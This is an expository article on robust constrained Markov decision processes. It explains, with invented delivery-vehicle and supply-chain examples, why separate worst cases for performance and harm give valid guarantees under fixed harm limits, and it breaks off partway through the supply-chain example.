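# Judging safety and performance under different worst-case worlds

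## Policies, uncertain worlds and limits on harm

A worst-case evaluation scores a system by how well it does under the least favourable conditions it has to cope with. Engineers use these evaluations where an average would hide too much. Autonomous systems, from delivery robots to language models that carry out tasks on a computer, usually get two scores. Performance measures how much of its job a system gets done, and harm measures the damage it does along the way. The lowest performance and the highest harm may come from different situations, and those situations may be incompatible. Whether a developer or regulator can rely on such a pair of scores depends on the exact form of the decision problem, which the mathematics of sequential decisions can describe precisely.

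### Markov decision processes

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step, the system is in some state, which includes everything about its situation that affects what happens next. For a delivery vehicle, that might be its position, its speed and the parcels on board. The system takes an action, such as braking or turning left, and chance determines the next state. The transition probabilities specify how likely each next state is, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system reached that state. Each step also yields a reward, which is a number.

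A policy, written π, is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. In general, the choice may depend on the whole history so far and may be random. A stationary policy depends only on the current state.

To compare policies one adds up the rewards of a run, with later rewards counting for less. If the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, a run with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on has the discounted return

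r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. Grand-Clément (2026) notes in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the discounted sum of rewards is random, because the same policy can produce different runs in the same environment. The usual objective is the expected value of this sum, which is the average over all the runs the policy could produce, each weighted by its probability.

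### Limits on harm

One could make a vehicle careful by subtracting something from its reward for every collision, but then somebody has to decide how much. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, warn that tuning such a penalty may cost too much, and that a penalty set in advance may produce an unsafe policy. A constrained MDP keeps the two quantities apart. Each step produces a cost beside the reward, the expected discounted sum of the costs is the policy's harm C(π), and the problem reads

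maximize R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where R(π) is the expected return and d is the limit, the largest harm allowed.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) credits the model to Altman's 1999 book and describes seven common ways of writing the limit. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, and safe reinforcement learning does so under limits of this sort. The expected sum is among the most popular formulations, partly because it gives harm the same mathematical form as performance, so methods for handling one carry over to the other. The survey's applications include fine-tuning language models, where performance is helpfulness and harm is toxic or discriminatory output.

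A limit on expected harm applies to the average over runs, so single runs can go far above it. Suppose the limit is d = 2, and a vehicle does no harm on nine days out of ten and harm of 20 on the tenth. Its expected harm is 2, which meets the limit, but on every tenth day it does ten times that much harm. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, raise this objection with the example of a robot that reaches a crowded area. An average risk that looked acceptable when the robot set out does little to reassure the people now around it. They propose setting a new limit on the expected future harm after every history that the robot may actually encounter.

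Other authors change what the limit applies to. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concerns the greatest harm at any moment of a run. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes limits on the average harm over the worst few per cent of runs, known in finance as conditional value at risk. The strictest version that Wachi and colleagues list requires a run's total harm, or its harm at each step, to stay within the limit with probability one. Tangri and Calliess limit the probability that a run exceeds the limit, and their experiments show that mean harm can be a poor guide to that probability. In one task, a simulated agent had to reach a target while avoiding hazardous areas, with a limit of 100 on the harm of a run. Their method produced policies whose mean harm was about five standard deviations below the limit, yet roughly one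 run in a hundred exceeded it. A bell curve with the same mean and spread would have predicted fewer than one in a million.

The choice among these measures depends on the application. An average is enough for a company that pays for scratched bumpers, but a hospital robot probably needs a stricter measure. Below, C stands for expected harm unless otherwise stated.

### Uncertain worlds

All of this assumes that the transition probabilities are known, but engineers usually have to estimate them from data, and the estimates contain errors. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) starts from the observation that the best policy for an estimated model can do badly in the real environment even when the errors are modest.

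A robust MDP therefore replaces the single set of probabilities with many. Call one complete way in which the environment, or an attacker, might behave a world, written w. In an MDP a world fixes the probability of every next state for every state and action. The uncertainty set U is the collection of worlds that a system has to cope with. The term comes from robust optimization, where Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998), in *Robust Convex Optimization*, studied problems with inexact data and required every constraint to hold for all values of the data in U. Performance and harm now depend on the world as well as on the policy, so they become R(π,w) and C(π,w). A robust MDP asks for the policy whose lowest return is highest:

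maximize over π the minimum, over all w in U, of R(π,w).

This formula handles two kinds of ignorance differently. Within a world, chance decides whether a particular tyre slips at a particular corner, and the formula averages over the possible outcomes. The worlds themselves have no probabilities, so the formula takes the minimum across them. Iyengar, following decision analysts, uses "uncertainty" for chances that can be given numbers and "ambiguity" for the rest, so in his terms an uncertainty set describes ambiguity.

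Planning for the worst world reduces performance in others. Iyengar measured this on randomly generated stopping problems, in which the decision maker chooses at each step whether to collect a payment and quit or continue. He built U from the statistical error in the estimates. At a confidence level of 95 per cent, the robust policy gave up about 15 per cent of the return in the estimated world, but its worst-case return was more than two and a half times that of the ordinary policy. The problems were artificial, and he calls the results preliminary. *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) also reports a path-planning example in which the robust strategy had a much better worst-case expected travel time, even with a crude guess at the size of the uncertainty.

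### Rectangularity

How hard it is to find the worst world depends on the shape of U. In an ordinary MDP one can work out the value V(s) of each state s by a recursion. The value is the best that any action a can offer, counting the immediate reward and the discounted average value of the next state s′:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) ].

For each state and action, the robust version uses the permitted probabilities that make the sum smallest. When each probability can lie anywhere within an interval, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple procedure for finding them. The procedure assigns every next state its lowest permitted probability, then distributes the remaining probability, starting with the worst state and raising each in turn to its upper bound until none remains.

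This works only if the worst transition can be chosen independently for each state and action, so that the choice for one state-action pair never restricts the choice for another. This condition is called (s,a)-rectangularity. In the literature, an imagined opponent called nature makes these choices.

Iyengar took the term "rectangularity" from the economists Epstein and Schneider and proved that, for rectangular sets, the robust recursion gives the true worst-case value. The journal version, Iyengar (2005), appeared in the same year as Nilim and El Ghaoui's article, and later authors cite the two together as the origin of the approach. A shorter paper by Nilim and El Ghaoui, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, sets up the same game between a controller and nature. It takes the worst case separately for each row of the transition matrix, which amounts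 to rectangularity, though the paper doesn't use the term. It reports that this requires almost no extra computation.

The drawback of this convenience is that rectangularity can combine parts of different models and produce a probability that none of them allows. Iyengar illustrates this with an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, announces after one step whether it is green, and shows its colour after two. Let the number of blue balls lie between 15 and 45 (figures chosen here for the arithmetic). The chance of red is one third whatever the mix. Rectangularity, however, allows a different mix at each step. With 15 blue balls at the first step, the chance that the ball is not green is one half. With 45 blue balls at the second, the chance that a ball that is not green is red is 30 in 75, or two fifths. Multiplying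 the two gives red a chance of one fifth, which is impossible for any single urn that fits the description.

For a single score, this error is at least on the cautious side. Adding worlds to U can lower the worst-case return but never raise it, so a guarantee that holds for the larger, rectangular set also holds for the original one. The resulting policies may still be more cautious than necessary. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* and mention looser conditions, such as one under which the worst case is chosen independently for each state but not for each action. Without any condition on U, even computing a single policy's worst case is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large problem.

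Rectangularity in Iyengar's sense also lets nature choose again each time the system returns to the same state. He thinks this may suit a road network, where conditions can change before a driver comes back to the same junction, but may not suit a data network, where a message can return before anything has changed. He shows that a stationary policy has the same worst-case value whether or not nature must repeat its choice.

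### A delivery vehicle on two roads

An invented example combines the limit on harm with the uncertainty set U. A delivery vehicle has to work in two worlds, one where the road is clear all day and one where it is icy all day. U contains only these two worlds. Suilen and colleagues call a model with a finite list of complete environments a multi-environment MDP, and such a list is generally not rectangular. A rectangular version would also contain days with ice on one street and dry asphalt on the next.

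The operator can choose between two policies. Policy A stays on a main road that the city salts, so the weather doesn't affect it. Policy B takes a shortcut that is fast when the road is clear and very slow when it is icy. Performance and harm are expected values on arbitrary scales, where higher performance is better and higher harm is worse.

| Policy | Clear road: performance | Clear road: harm | Icy road: performance | Icy road: harm |
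|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

A robust constrained MDP is a model with both an uncertainty set U and a limit on harm. It uses U twice, once to find a policy's lowest performance and once to find its highest harm. Policy A's lowest performance is 6 and its highest harm is 2, and both values are the same on either road. Policy B's lowest performance is 5, on ice, and its highest harm is also 5, on the clear road.

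B's worst performance and worst harm, both 5, occur on different roads, so the pair does not describe any single outcome. B does no harm when it crawls, and it is delivering at full speed when it does harm. The pair also makes B look worse than A on both measures, although B delivers more than A on a clear road and does less harm than A on ice. An operator with a fixed limit on harm will use the two figures differently from one who puts a price on each unit of harm.

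## Which worst world counts: separate, joint and shared worst cases

Policy B's two fives came from two separate searches through U, and most researchers who combine limits on harm with uncertain dynamics also search twice. Some measure harm only in the world that is worst for performance, and others look for the world in which some combination of performance and harm is worst. All three groups call their model a robust constrained MDP, so a reader can't tell from the name which calculation produced a given worst-case figure.

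### Separate worst cases

The separate worst cases of a policy π are the two numbers

min over w in U of R(π,w)  and  max over w′ in U of C(π,w′).

The prime on the second w means that the two worlds can differ. When harm is limited to d, the task is to find the policy with the highest first number among those whose second number is at most d.

Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, state the problem in this form and call it the robust return robust constraint objective, or R3C. They have in mind a controller trained in a simulator and then installed on a machine with worn parts or uncalibrated sensors. The mismatch can lower the controller's return and can also make it exceed a limit that it stayed within during training. R3C evaluates the return and the constrained quantity separately, each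 under the perturbation that is worst for it.

*Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miao and Zou, 2022) defines the problem the same way, but with the sign reversed. It constrains utilities, which have to stay above a threshold, so the worst case of each is its minimum. In one example, a drone runs out of battery and crashes because the real environment differs from the training model.

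*Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate worst world for the objective and for each limit, so a problem with N limits can involve N + 1 different worlds. In an example where U has only two members, one world is worst for the objective and the other is worst for the limited cost, for both of the policies compared. Kitamura and colleagues acknowledge in an erratum that the paper's main result, about computing good policies, is wrong, but the definition doesn't depend on it. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) and the 2026 paper by Kitamura and colleagues use the same definition, so it is still the usual one.

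### One action with two outcomes

The R3C training method shows what separate worst cases mean at the level of a single action. It starts from a standard device for handling limits, which is to subtract harm from performance at a price and let the algorithm adjust the price. The penalty weight λ is the price of one unit of harm, and the algorithm tries to maximize

R − λ(C − d).

When an algorithm adjusts λ to enforce a limit, λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. R3C raises λ whenever the estimated worst-case harm is above d and lowers it when the estimate is below d. Mankowitz and colleagues drop the term λd because it is constant for a given λ and so doesn't affect which policy is best.

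During training the agent acts in an ordinary simulator. From the same state and with the same action, the program also runs one step in each of several altered simulators, which might have a longer pole to balance or a heavier one. Each simulator supplies one possible next state. The program keeps two running estimates for every state, the future performance V and the future harm V_C, and looks both up for each of the possible next states s′. It then updates the estimates for the current state s:

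V(s) = r + γ × (lowest V among the next states)

V_C(s) = c + γ × (highest V_C among the next states)

where r and c are the reward and cost of the step just taken. The score of the state is V(s) − λV_C(s).

Suppose that an action can lead to three next states with the following estimates. The figures are invented, and λ is 2.

| Next state | Future performance V | Future harm V_C | V − 2V_C |
|---|---|---|---|
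| 1 | 40 | 2 | 36 |
| 2 | 50 | 6 | 38 |
| 3 | 43 | 5 | 33 |

Suppose the step itself gives a reward of 1 and causes no harm, and γ is 0.9. The update takes performance from state 1, which gives 1 + 0.9 × 40 = 37, and harm from state 2, which gives 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. The score is 37 − 2 × 5.4 = 26.2. Landing in any one of the three states would give a higher score. The worst of them on the combined measure is state 3, which gives 1 + 0.9 × 33 = 30.7.

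The gap can grow over later steps. The estimate of performance continues from state 1 and the estimate of harm from state 2, so the two imagined runs separate at the first step and need not meet again. Mankowitz and colleagues prove, treating performance and harm separately, that repeating the update makes each estimate settle on its own worst-case value. This is enough for the calculation to work, even if no single world produces both values.

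Assuming rectangularity adds a second kind of pessimism. The program picks the worst simulator afresh at every step, so the imagined pole can be long at one moment and short at the next. This would happen even if the program tracked only performance.

### One criterion's worst world for both scores

Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2020) objected early on to judging performance and harm on two different runs. The problem statement in *Robust Constrained-MDPs* uses separate worst cases. But when they derive the training rule, they remark that performance and harm "are coupled together in reality", since a system collects both along the one path it follows through the world. They therefore use a single world for both calculations, either the worst one for performance or the worst one for harm, depending on which the designer cares about more.

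If the designer chooses performance, the procedure finds a world w_R in which R(π,w) is lowest and uses the pair

R(π,w_R) and C(π,w_R).

Both values in this pair come from the same world, so they could occur together, whereas separate worst cases may not. But choosing the world by lowest performance can miss the highest harm. Policy B performs worst on the icy road, where its harm is 0, so it meets a limit of 2 even though it does harm of 5 on a clear road. Choosing the world by highest harm has the opposite problem. It captures the harm of 5 on the clear road, but it also records a performance of 10, which is double the policy's performance on the icy road.

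Russel and colleagues' published algorithm uses the first option. At every step it computes the transition probabilities that are worst for performance, draws the next state from them, and records both performance and harm along the resulting run. It then compares the recorded harm with the limit and adjusts λ accordingly. Harm that occurs only in other worlds does not affect λ. The paper's objective takes the maximum of harm over all of U, so a reader who looked only at the objective would expect more protection than the algorithm gives.

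*Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens, 2023) defines its model with a single worst-case world for both performance and harm. The worst-case dynamics are those that minimize performance, and harm must stay within the limit under the same dynamics. Bossens notes that one could choose the dynamics by harm instead. He criticizes the earlier algorithm for guarding against the worst case for either performance or harm, but never for the combination of the two that training is supposed to improve.

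If two worlds tie for the lowest performance but differ in the amount of harm, the reported harm depends on which world the program happens to select.

The one-world method is safe for a policy if some world gives both its lowest performance and its highest harm. This is a common worst world. If ice made a vehicle slower and also made it skid into parked cars, the icy road would be a common worst world, and a search for the worst case of either quantity would find it, barring ties. But establishing that a policy has a common worst world requires searching for both worst cases, which the method was meant to avoid.

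### The joint worst case

The third approach keeps performance and harm in the same world and looks for the world where the combination is worst. For a penalty weight λ, the joint worst case of a policy is

min over w in U of [ R(π,w) − λC(π,w) ].

Bossens calls his version the robust Lagrangian because an objective that includes Lagrange multipliers is called a Lagrangian. In the table of next states, the joint worst case is state 3, with a value of 33. State 3 has neither the lowest performance nor the highest harm, so neither one-world search would have found it.

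Bossens's uncertainty set U contains every distribution over next states whose absolute differences from the estimated probabilities add up to at most α. He derives α from the number of observations, so more data means a smaller U. Russel and colleagues build their sets in the same way. Bossens argues that such a set covers a much wider range of dynamics than the handful of simulators in R3C.

The worst distribution in such a set shifts probability α/2 from the best next states to the worst one. Which states are best and worst depends on the criterion. Suppose the three next states above have estimated probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and α is 0.2, so a probability of 0.1 can be shifted.

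| What the adversary makes worst | Shift of probability | Expected V − 2V_C |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (estimated probabilities) | none | 36.2 |
| Performance | from state 2 to state 1 | 36.0 |
| Harm | from state 1 to state 2 | 36.4 |
| The combined score | from state 2 to state 3 | 35.7 |

The shift that is worst for performance is the exact reverse of the shift that is worst for harm. The shift that is worst for harm raises the combined score above its value under the estimated probabilities. A policy trained on the combined score against an adversary that chooses this shift would therefore face an easier problem than with no adversary. Separate worst cases take performance from the first shift and harm from the second, which gives 43.6 − 2 × 4.6 = 34.4, a lower score than any single distribution in the set gives.

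This order always holds, because in every world performance is at least its minimum over U and harm is at most its maximum. Subtracting λ times the highest harm from the lowest performance gives a number no greater than the joint worst case, which is no greater than the combined score in any single world. That number equals the joint worst case whenever one world has both the lowest performance and the highest harm.

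Wang and colleagues point out that in a model without uncertainty, a weighted sum of two expected returns is itself an expected return. One can therefore give each step the reward r − λc and proceed as in any MDP. The joint worst case keeps this property for a fixed λ, because it is the worst-case return of a robust MDP with that reward. Separate worst cases lose it, since the transitions that minimize performance may differ from those that maximize harm.

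Both the joint worst case and the world that produces it depend on λ, the weight on harm. Policy B scores 10 − 5λ on the clear road and 5 on the icy road for any λ, so the icy road is worse when λ is below 1 and the clear road is worse when λ is above 1. The search for the worst world becomes a search for the lowest performance as λ shrinks towards zero, and for the highest harm as λ grows.

A joint search can therefore miss a breach of a limit. With λ at one half, the joint worst world for policy B is the icy road, where harm is 0. An algorithm that adjusts λ according to the harm in that world will lower λ further, because harm there is below the limit of 2, even though B exceeds the limit on the clear road. Bossens's algorithms adjust the multiplier according to harm along runs in the adversary's world, so they could in principle have this problem. In his experiments, the robust Lagrangian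 nevertheless did best overall when he combined it with an adversary that started from the estimated dynamics and gradually became harsher.

### Points and sets in robust multi-objective optimization

The same choice arises in multi-objective optimization, and the field's vocabulary makes it easier to see what each option discards. Multi-objective optimization doesn't require deciding how much of one objective is worth giving up for another. A solution is efficient if no other solution is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Under uncertainty, each solution has a set of possible outcomes, called its outcome set, instead of a single outcome. For a policy, this set contains one pair of performance and harm for each world in U.

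Kuroiwa and Lee proposed in 2012 to take the worst value of each objective separately and compare solutions by the resulting lists. Schmidt, Schöbel and Thom (2018), in *Min-ordering and max-ordering scalarization methods for multi-objective robust optimization*, call a solution point-based efficient if it is efficient in this comparison. They warn that the point made of worst values can lie far from any outcome that could happen. Ehrgott, Ide and Schöbel responded to this problem in 2014 by comparing whole outcome sets. Under their definition, solution x′ beats solution x if, for every outcome of x′, there is an outcome of x that is no better on any objective and worse on at least one. A solution is set-based efficient if no other solution beats it.

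The two definitions give different results in a small example from Schmidt and colleagues. It has three solutions, two scenarios and two objectives, and lower numbers are better. Elsewhere, they describe a student organization that picks a dish to sell in several university towns before it knows what the ingredients will cost. The numbers in the small example are easier to follow as prices in two such towns.

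| Dish | Scenario 1: prices in towns 1 and 2 | Scenario 2: prices in towns 1 and 2 | Highest price in each town |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.5 and 1.5 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| x₂ | 0.5 and 4 | 4 and 0.5 | 4 and 4 |
| x₃ | 1 and 3 | 3 and 1 | 3 and 3 |

The point-based comparison uses the last column. Dish x₁ has the lower worst price in both towns, so it is the only point-based efficient choice. But in each scenario, x₂ costs 4 in only one town and 0.5 in the other.

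The set-based comparison takes this into account. For x₁ to beat x₂, some outcome of x₂ would have to cost at least 1.5 in both towns, but each includes a price of 0.5. Dish x₁ fails to beat x₃ for the same reason, since each outcome of x₃ includes a price of 1. Dish x₃ doesn't beat x₂ either, because its outcome of 1 and 3 costs at least 1 in both towns, and every outcome of x₂ includes a price of 0.5. Dish x₂ can't beat either of the others, because it has a price of 4 and they never cost more than 3. The same check rules out x₃ beating x₁. All three dishes are therefore set-based efficient.

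The two delivery policies behave like this too: only A is point-based efficient, but both are set-based efficient.

Set-based efficiency is a weak recommendation, however. It means only that no rival is better in the required sense, and x₂ is hard to defend on most ways of adding up the prices. For any positive weights on the two towns that sum to one, the worst-case weighted price is 1.5 for x₁, at least 2.25 for x₂ and at least 2 for x₃, so a joint worst case with a weighted score would always choose x₁. Ide, Köbis and colleagues (2014), in *The relationship between multi-objective robustness concepts and set-valued optimization*, prove that minimizing the worst case of a positively weighted sum always yields a set-based efficient solution, provided the worst case is attained. The dishes are a counterexample to the converse, because no such weights lead to x₂ or x₃.

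Another rule does lead to x₂. Schmidt and colleagues study a score that takes the lower of the two towns' prices in each scenario, then the highest of these across scenarios. It gives 1.5 for x₁, 0.5 for x₂ and 1 for x₃. They also study the opposite score, the highest price that any student pays in either town under any scenario. Its values are 1.5, 4 and 3, which can be read off the last column of the table. The result is the same whether one finds the highest price in each town and then compares towns, or finds the highest price in each scenario and then compares scenarios. Separate worst cases therefore lose no information when the combined score is the larger of two quantities that should be low, but they do when it is a sum, because a low price in one town can then offset a high price in the other.

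The set-based definition ignores which scenario produced which outcome, so the outcome of x that makes x′ the winner may come from a different scenario. If two policies have the same outcome set, the definition treats them as equal, even if one does harm on clear roads and the other does the same harm on icy roads. An operator who knows that clear days are far more common would want to know which scenario each outcome came from.

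### When separate and joint worst cases agree

The two definitions of efficiency coincide if each objective has its own uncertainty. Ide and colleagues report that Kuroiwa and Lee's original definition used a separate uncertainty set for each objective. The point of worst values was therefore a possible outcome, but it can be impossible when other authors apply the same formula to a single set that all the objectives share.

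Suppose that traffic affects only how much a vehicle delivers, and brake wear affects only how much harm it does. Traffic may be light or heavy and the brakes good or worn, and U contains all four combinations. Performance is lowest whenever traffic is heavy, and harm is highest whenever the brakes are worn. U includes a world with both, so that world is a common worst world for performance and harm.

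The two definitions of efficiency must then agree. Each solution's outcome set contains a worst point, which has the set's worst value on every objective, and comparing two sets gives the same result as comparing their worst points. If x′ beats x as a set, then some outcome of x is worse than the worst point of x′, so the worst point of x is also worse than the worst point of x′. Conversely, if the worst point of x is worse than that of x′, it is worse than every outcome of x′, so x′ beats x as a set.

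Schöbel and Zhou-Kangas (2021) note in *The price of multiobjective robustness* that the argument can fail if one uncertain parameter influences more than one objective. Even then, a common worst world would still exist if ice lowered deliveries and raised harm, because both scores would get worse. The agreement can break when the same change makes one score better and the other worse, as with policy B, where ice lowers both deliveries and harm. It can also break when U lacks some combinations of parameter values. If a garage kept vehicles with worn brakes off the road during rush hour, U would lose the world with heavy traffic and worn brakes, and the two worst cases would again belong to different worlds.

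### Double pessimism and rectangularity

The phrase "double pessimism" already has a meaning in reinforcement learning that is easy to confuse with separate worst cases. *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Blanchet, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses it for learning from a fixed set of recorded data, with no further trials. Such a learner has reason to be cautious both because the data leave some doubt about the environment they were recorded in and because the policy may run in a different environment.

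Their method handles the two doubts in turn. It first uses the data to build a set of models that contains the recorded environment with high probability. Around each model, it then adds altered models to allow for later changes. A policy's value is its lowest return across all these altered models. If the data suggest that a tyre slips on 8 to 12 per cent of corners, and conditions may raise the rate by another 5 points, the method can plan for a rate as high as 17 per cent.

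Double pessimism minimizes the same quantity, the return, twice. This is equivalent to minimizing once over a larger set, so double pessimism is a single worst case with a larger U. One world attains this worst case or comes arbitrarily close to it, and there is no second score whose worst world might conflict with it. More recordings reduce the uncertainty about the original environment, but they don't reduce the allowance for later changes, which the designer sets.

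Rectangularity can also be confused with separate worst cases, because both let nature make independent choices. Under rectangularity, nature chooses independently for different states and actions within one world. A day with ice on one street and dry asphalt on the next may be unlikely, but it is one complete world in which a policy's performance and harm can both be computed. Separate worst cases let nature choose a different world for each score, so one score can come from an icy day and the other from a clear one. This happens even when U contains only those two days and is not rectangular.

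A method can have both kinds of independence or only one. R3C has both, while Bossens's robust Lagrangian has a rectangular set but evaluates performance and harm in the same world. Under looser forms of rectangularity, the worst cases for performance and harm can still occur in different worlds. In what Kitamura and colleagues call r-rectangularity, every row of transition probabilities is a fixed mixture of r underlying distributions, and only those r distributions vary independently. Different states can then share underlying distributions, which rules out some of the stranger worlds, but the lowest performance and the highest harm may still occur under different choices of the same distribution.

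Rectangularity can occasionally produce a world that is worst for both performance and harm. If the only uncertain transitions that affect performance are on the motorway, and the only ones that affect harm are in the city centre, a rectangular set contains a world where both are as bad as the set allows. If even one uncertain transition affects both, as in the table of three next states, there may be no such world.

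## Fixed limits on harm: why separate worst cases are coherent

Many policies have no single world that is worst for both performance and harm. They don't need one when harm has a fixed limit, because the operator then wants two guarantees, one about performance and one about harm, and can check each in the world that is worst for it.

### Two promises in every world

Suppose the operator of the delivery vehicle wants performance of at least v and harm of at most d, whichever world in U turns out to be real. In symbols, the requirement is

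for every w in U: R(π,w) ≥ v and C(π,w) ≤ d.

A requirement of this form splits in two. If everyone in a cinema is over 18 and has a ticket, then everyone is over 18 and everyone has a ticket, and the reverse also holds. An inspector can check ages on one round and tickets on another. In the same way, the operator's requirement is equivalent to

R(π,w) ≥ v for every w in U, and C(π,w′) ≤ d for every w′ in U.

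Performance is at least v in every world exactly when its minimum over U is at least v. Harm is at most d in every world exactly when its maximum over U is at most d. The requirement therefore becomes

min over w in U of R(π,w) ≥ v  and  max over w′ in U of C(π,w′) ≤ d.

The left-hand sides are the separate worst cases. Every step works in both directions, so a policy passes these two tests if and only if both promises hold in every world in U. The same reasoning applies with more limits. If there is one limit on injuries and another on property damage, performance and the two harms may each have a different worst world, but all three promises still hold in every world in U if the policy passes all three tests.

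The proof requires only that the real world belongs to U. Both bounds then hold in it, even if no world in U combines minimum performance with maximum harm. They also hold on average if the world varies from day to day, because an average of numbers that are all at least v is at least v. Suppose the road is icy on 30 per cent of days. Policy B then has an average performance of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5 and an average harm of 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 0 = 3.5. These satisfy the bounds from its separate worst cases, which are a performance of at least 5 and a harm of at most 5. The operator can rely on these bounds without knowing how often the road is icy.

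When a policy fails, its performance is below v or its harm is above d in at least one world in U. An operator with a fixed limit therefore never rejects a policy merely because it would have both low performance and high harm in a world that can't exist.

Both delivery policies meet a limit of d = 5, since A's highest harm is 2 and B's is 5. Policy A guarantees a performance of 6 and policy B a performance of 5, so an operator who wants the best guarantee chooses A. Only A meets a limit of d = 3, and neither policy meets a limit of d = 1.

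The operator ranks policies by their lowest performance, so it chooses A under the looser limit, even though A performs 4 units worse on every clear day and only 1 unit better on every icy day. The operator would make the same choice if nobody measured harm.

The ranking can be written as a limit. Varagapriya (2025), in *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models*, considers a factory owner who decides at regular intervals whether to repair a machine. The owner wants to keep the working cost low while the opportunity cost stays below a set amount. The problem is to find a policy and the smallest number z such that the working cost is at most z in every world and the opportunity cost is within its limit in every world. This z is the lowest bound on working cost that any permitted policy can guarantee. It corresponds to v, with the sign reversed because a cost should be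 low.

### What the argument assumes

The equivalence depends on four premises: both scores describe the same policy, both searches cover the same uncertainty set, the operator chooses a policy before learning which world is real, and the limit on harm applies in every world. The searches must also find the true extremes, since a search that misses the most harmful world doesn't give an upper bound on harm.

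If the performance and harm scores come from different policies, the pair may describe neither policy. Suppose a van has a speed governor that its driver can switch off. With the governor on, the van's lowest performance is 4 and its highest harm is 1 (the numbers are invented). With the governor off, both figures are 5. A tester who measures performance with the governor off and harm with it on will report 5 and 1, but neither setting has both scores. Testers of AI systems can make the same mistake by measuring capability on one version of a model and safeguards on another.

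The premise allows a system to react to its surroundings, as long as its safety and performance scores both come from the same policy. For example, a van that slows down when its wheels slip follows a single policy, which includes the instruction to slow down.

Using different uncertainty sets for performance and harm causes a similar problem. If a tester measures B's lowest performance only on clear roads but its highest harm on both kinds of road, the performance score is 10 and the harm score is 5. On an icy road B's performance is 5, half the reported score. When the sets differ, both scores are guaranteed to hold only in worlds that belong to both sets. A designer may have good reasons to search more widely for harm than for poor performance, but readers then need to know which worlds each score covers.

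Whether a limit applies in every world depends on the application. In *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski call a constraint hard if it must hold for all data in the uncertainty set. Their 1998 paper gives an example from the chemical industry, where each stage of a process uses material made by an earlier one. The exact contents of the raw materials vary, but a plan that uses more of a substance than the plant has made will stop the process. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski add that in other branches of engineering, breaking a physical constraint may cause an explosion or a collapse.

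A city might set a softer limit, requiring only that the vehicle's harm average at most 3 over a whole winter. If the road is icy on a fraction p of days, policy B's average harm is 5 × (1 − p), which meets the limit when p is at least 0.4. A test that rejects B because it does harm of 5 on a clear road would then be stricter than the city's rule. But to apply the city's rule, the operator has to know something about p, which the uncertainty set doesn't provide.

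Ben-Tal and Nemirovski accept that their method may seem too cautious when an occasional violation does little damage, but they advise trying it anyway, because the caution sometimes sacrifices almost no performance. Their example is a truss, a structure of thin bars joined at their ends. Its compliance measures how far it gives way under a load, so lower is better. The truss that was best for one planned load had a compliance of 1 under that load, but a force only a tenth as strong, applied elsewhere, raised the figure above 3,000. A robust design had a compliance of 1.0024 under the planned load, about a quarter of one per cent worse, and at most 1.003 under any of the small loads. Protection in every world may sacrifice more performance in other problems, but the example shows that a designer can't judge the loss from the strictness of the requirement alone.

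### Linked uncertainties and a fixed plan

The premise about timing is the hardest to test, because it interacts with how different uncertainties depend on one another. *When are static and adjustable robust optimization problems with constraint-wise uncertainty equivalent?* (Marandi and den Hertog, 2017) defines uncertainty as constraint-wise when the uncertain quantities fall into separate groups, one for the objective and one for each constraint, and every value in one group can occur with every value in the others. The earlier example of traffic and worn brakes fits this definition, but the weather in the example of policies A and B does not.

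Marandi and den Hertog note that constraint-wise uncertainty is called rectangularity in work on Markov decision processes. Rectangularity in that sense doesn't make performance independent of harm, since the same transitions affect both.

In *The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization*, Bertsimas, Na and colleagues (2023) study what happens when the uncertainties of different constraints are linked. They start from a constraint-wise set and remove the combinations that the link rules out, which leaves a coupled uncertainty set. If the plan must be fixed in advance, knowing about the link often doesn't help a planner find a cheaper one, even though fewer things can go wrong.

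Ben-Tal and Nemirovski observed in 1998 that the robust problem stays the same if each constraint gets its own copy of the uncertain data. This follows from the equivalence proved above. A fixed plan has to satisfy every constraint in every world, so we can check each constraint separately, using only the values that can occur in it. These values form the constraint's range, which is the projection of U onto that constraint. Removing combinations of values from U therefore leaves the problem unchanged as long as every constraint keeps its range.

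Bertsimas and colleagues illustrate this with a small supply chain. Goods travel from two sources through two distribution centres to two stores. Each source supplies one centre. Centre 1 can send goods to either store, while centre 2 can send them only to store 2. Each route can carry at most one unit. Moving a unit costs 100 from a source to a centre and 200 from a centre to a store, or 300 in total. Each store's demand is uncertain and lies between 0 and 1, and the plan must meet it in full.

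If the demands are independent and the planner fixes all shipments in advance, each store has to receive one unit. The total cost is 2 × 300 = 600.

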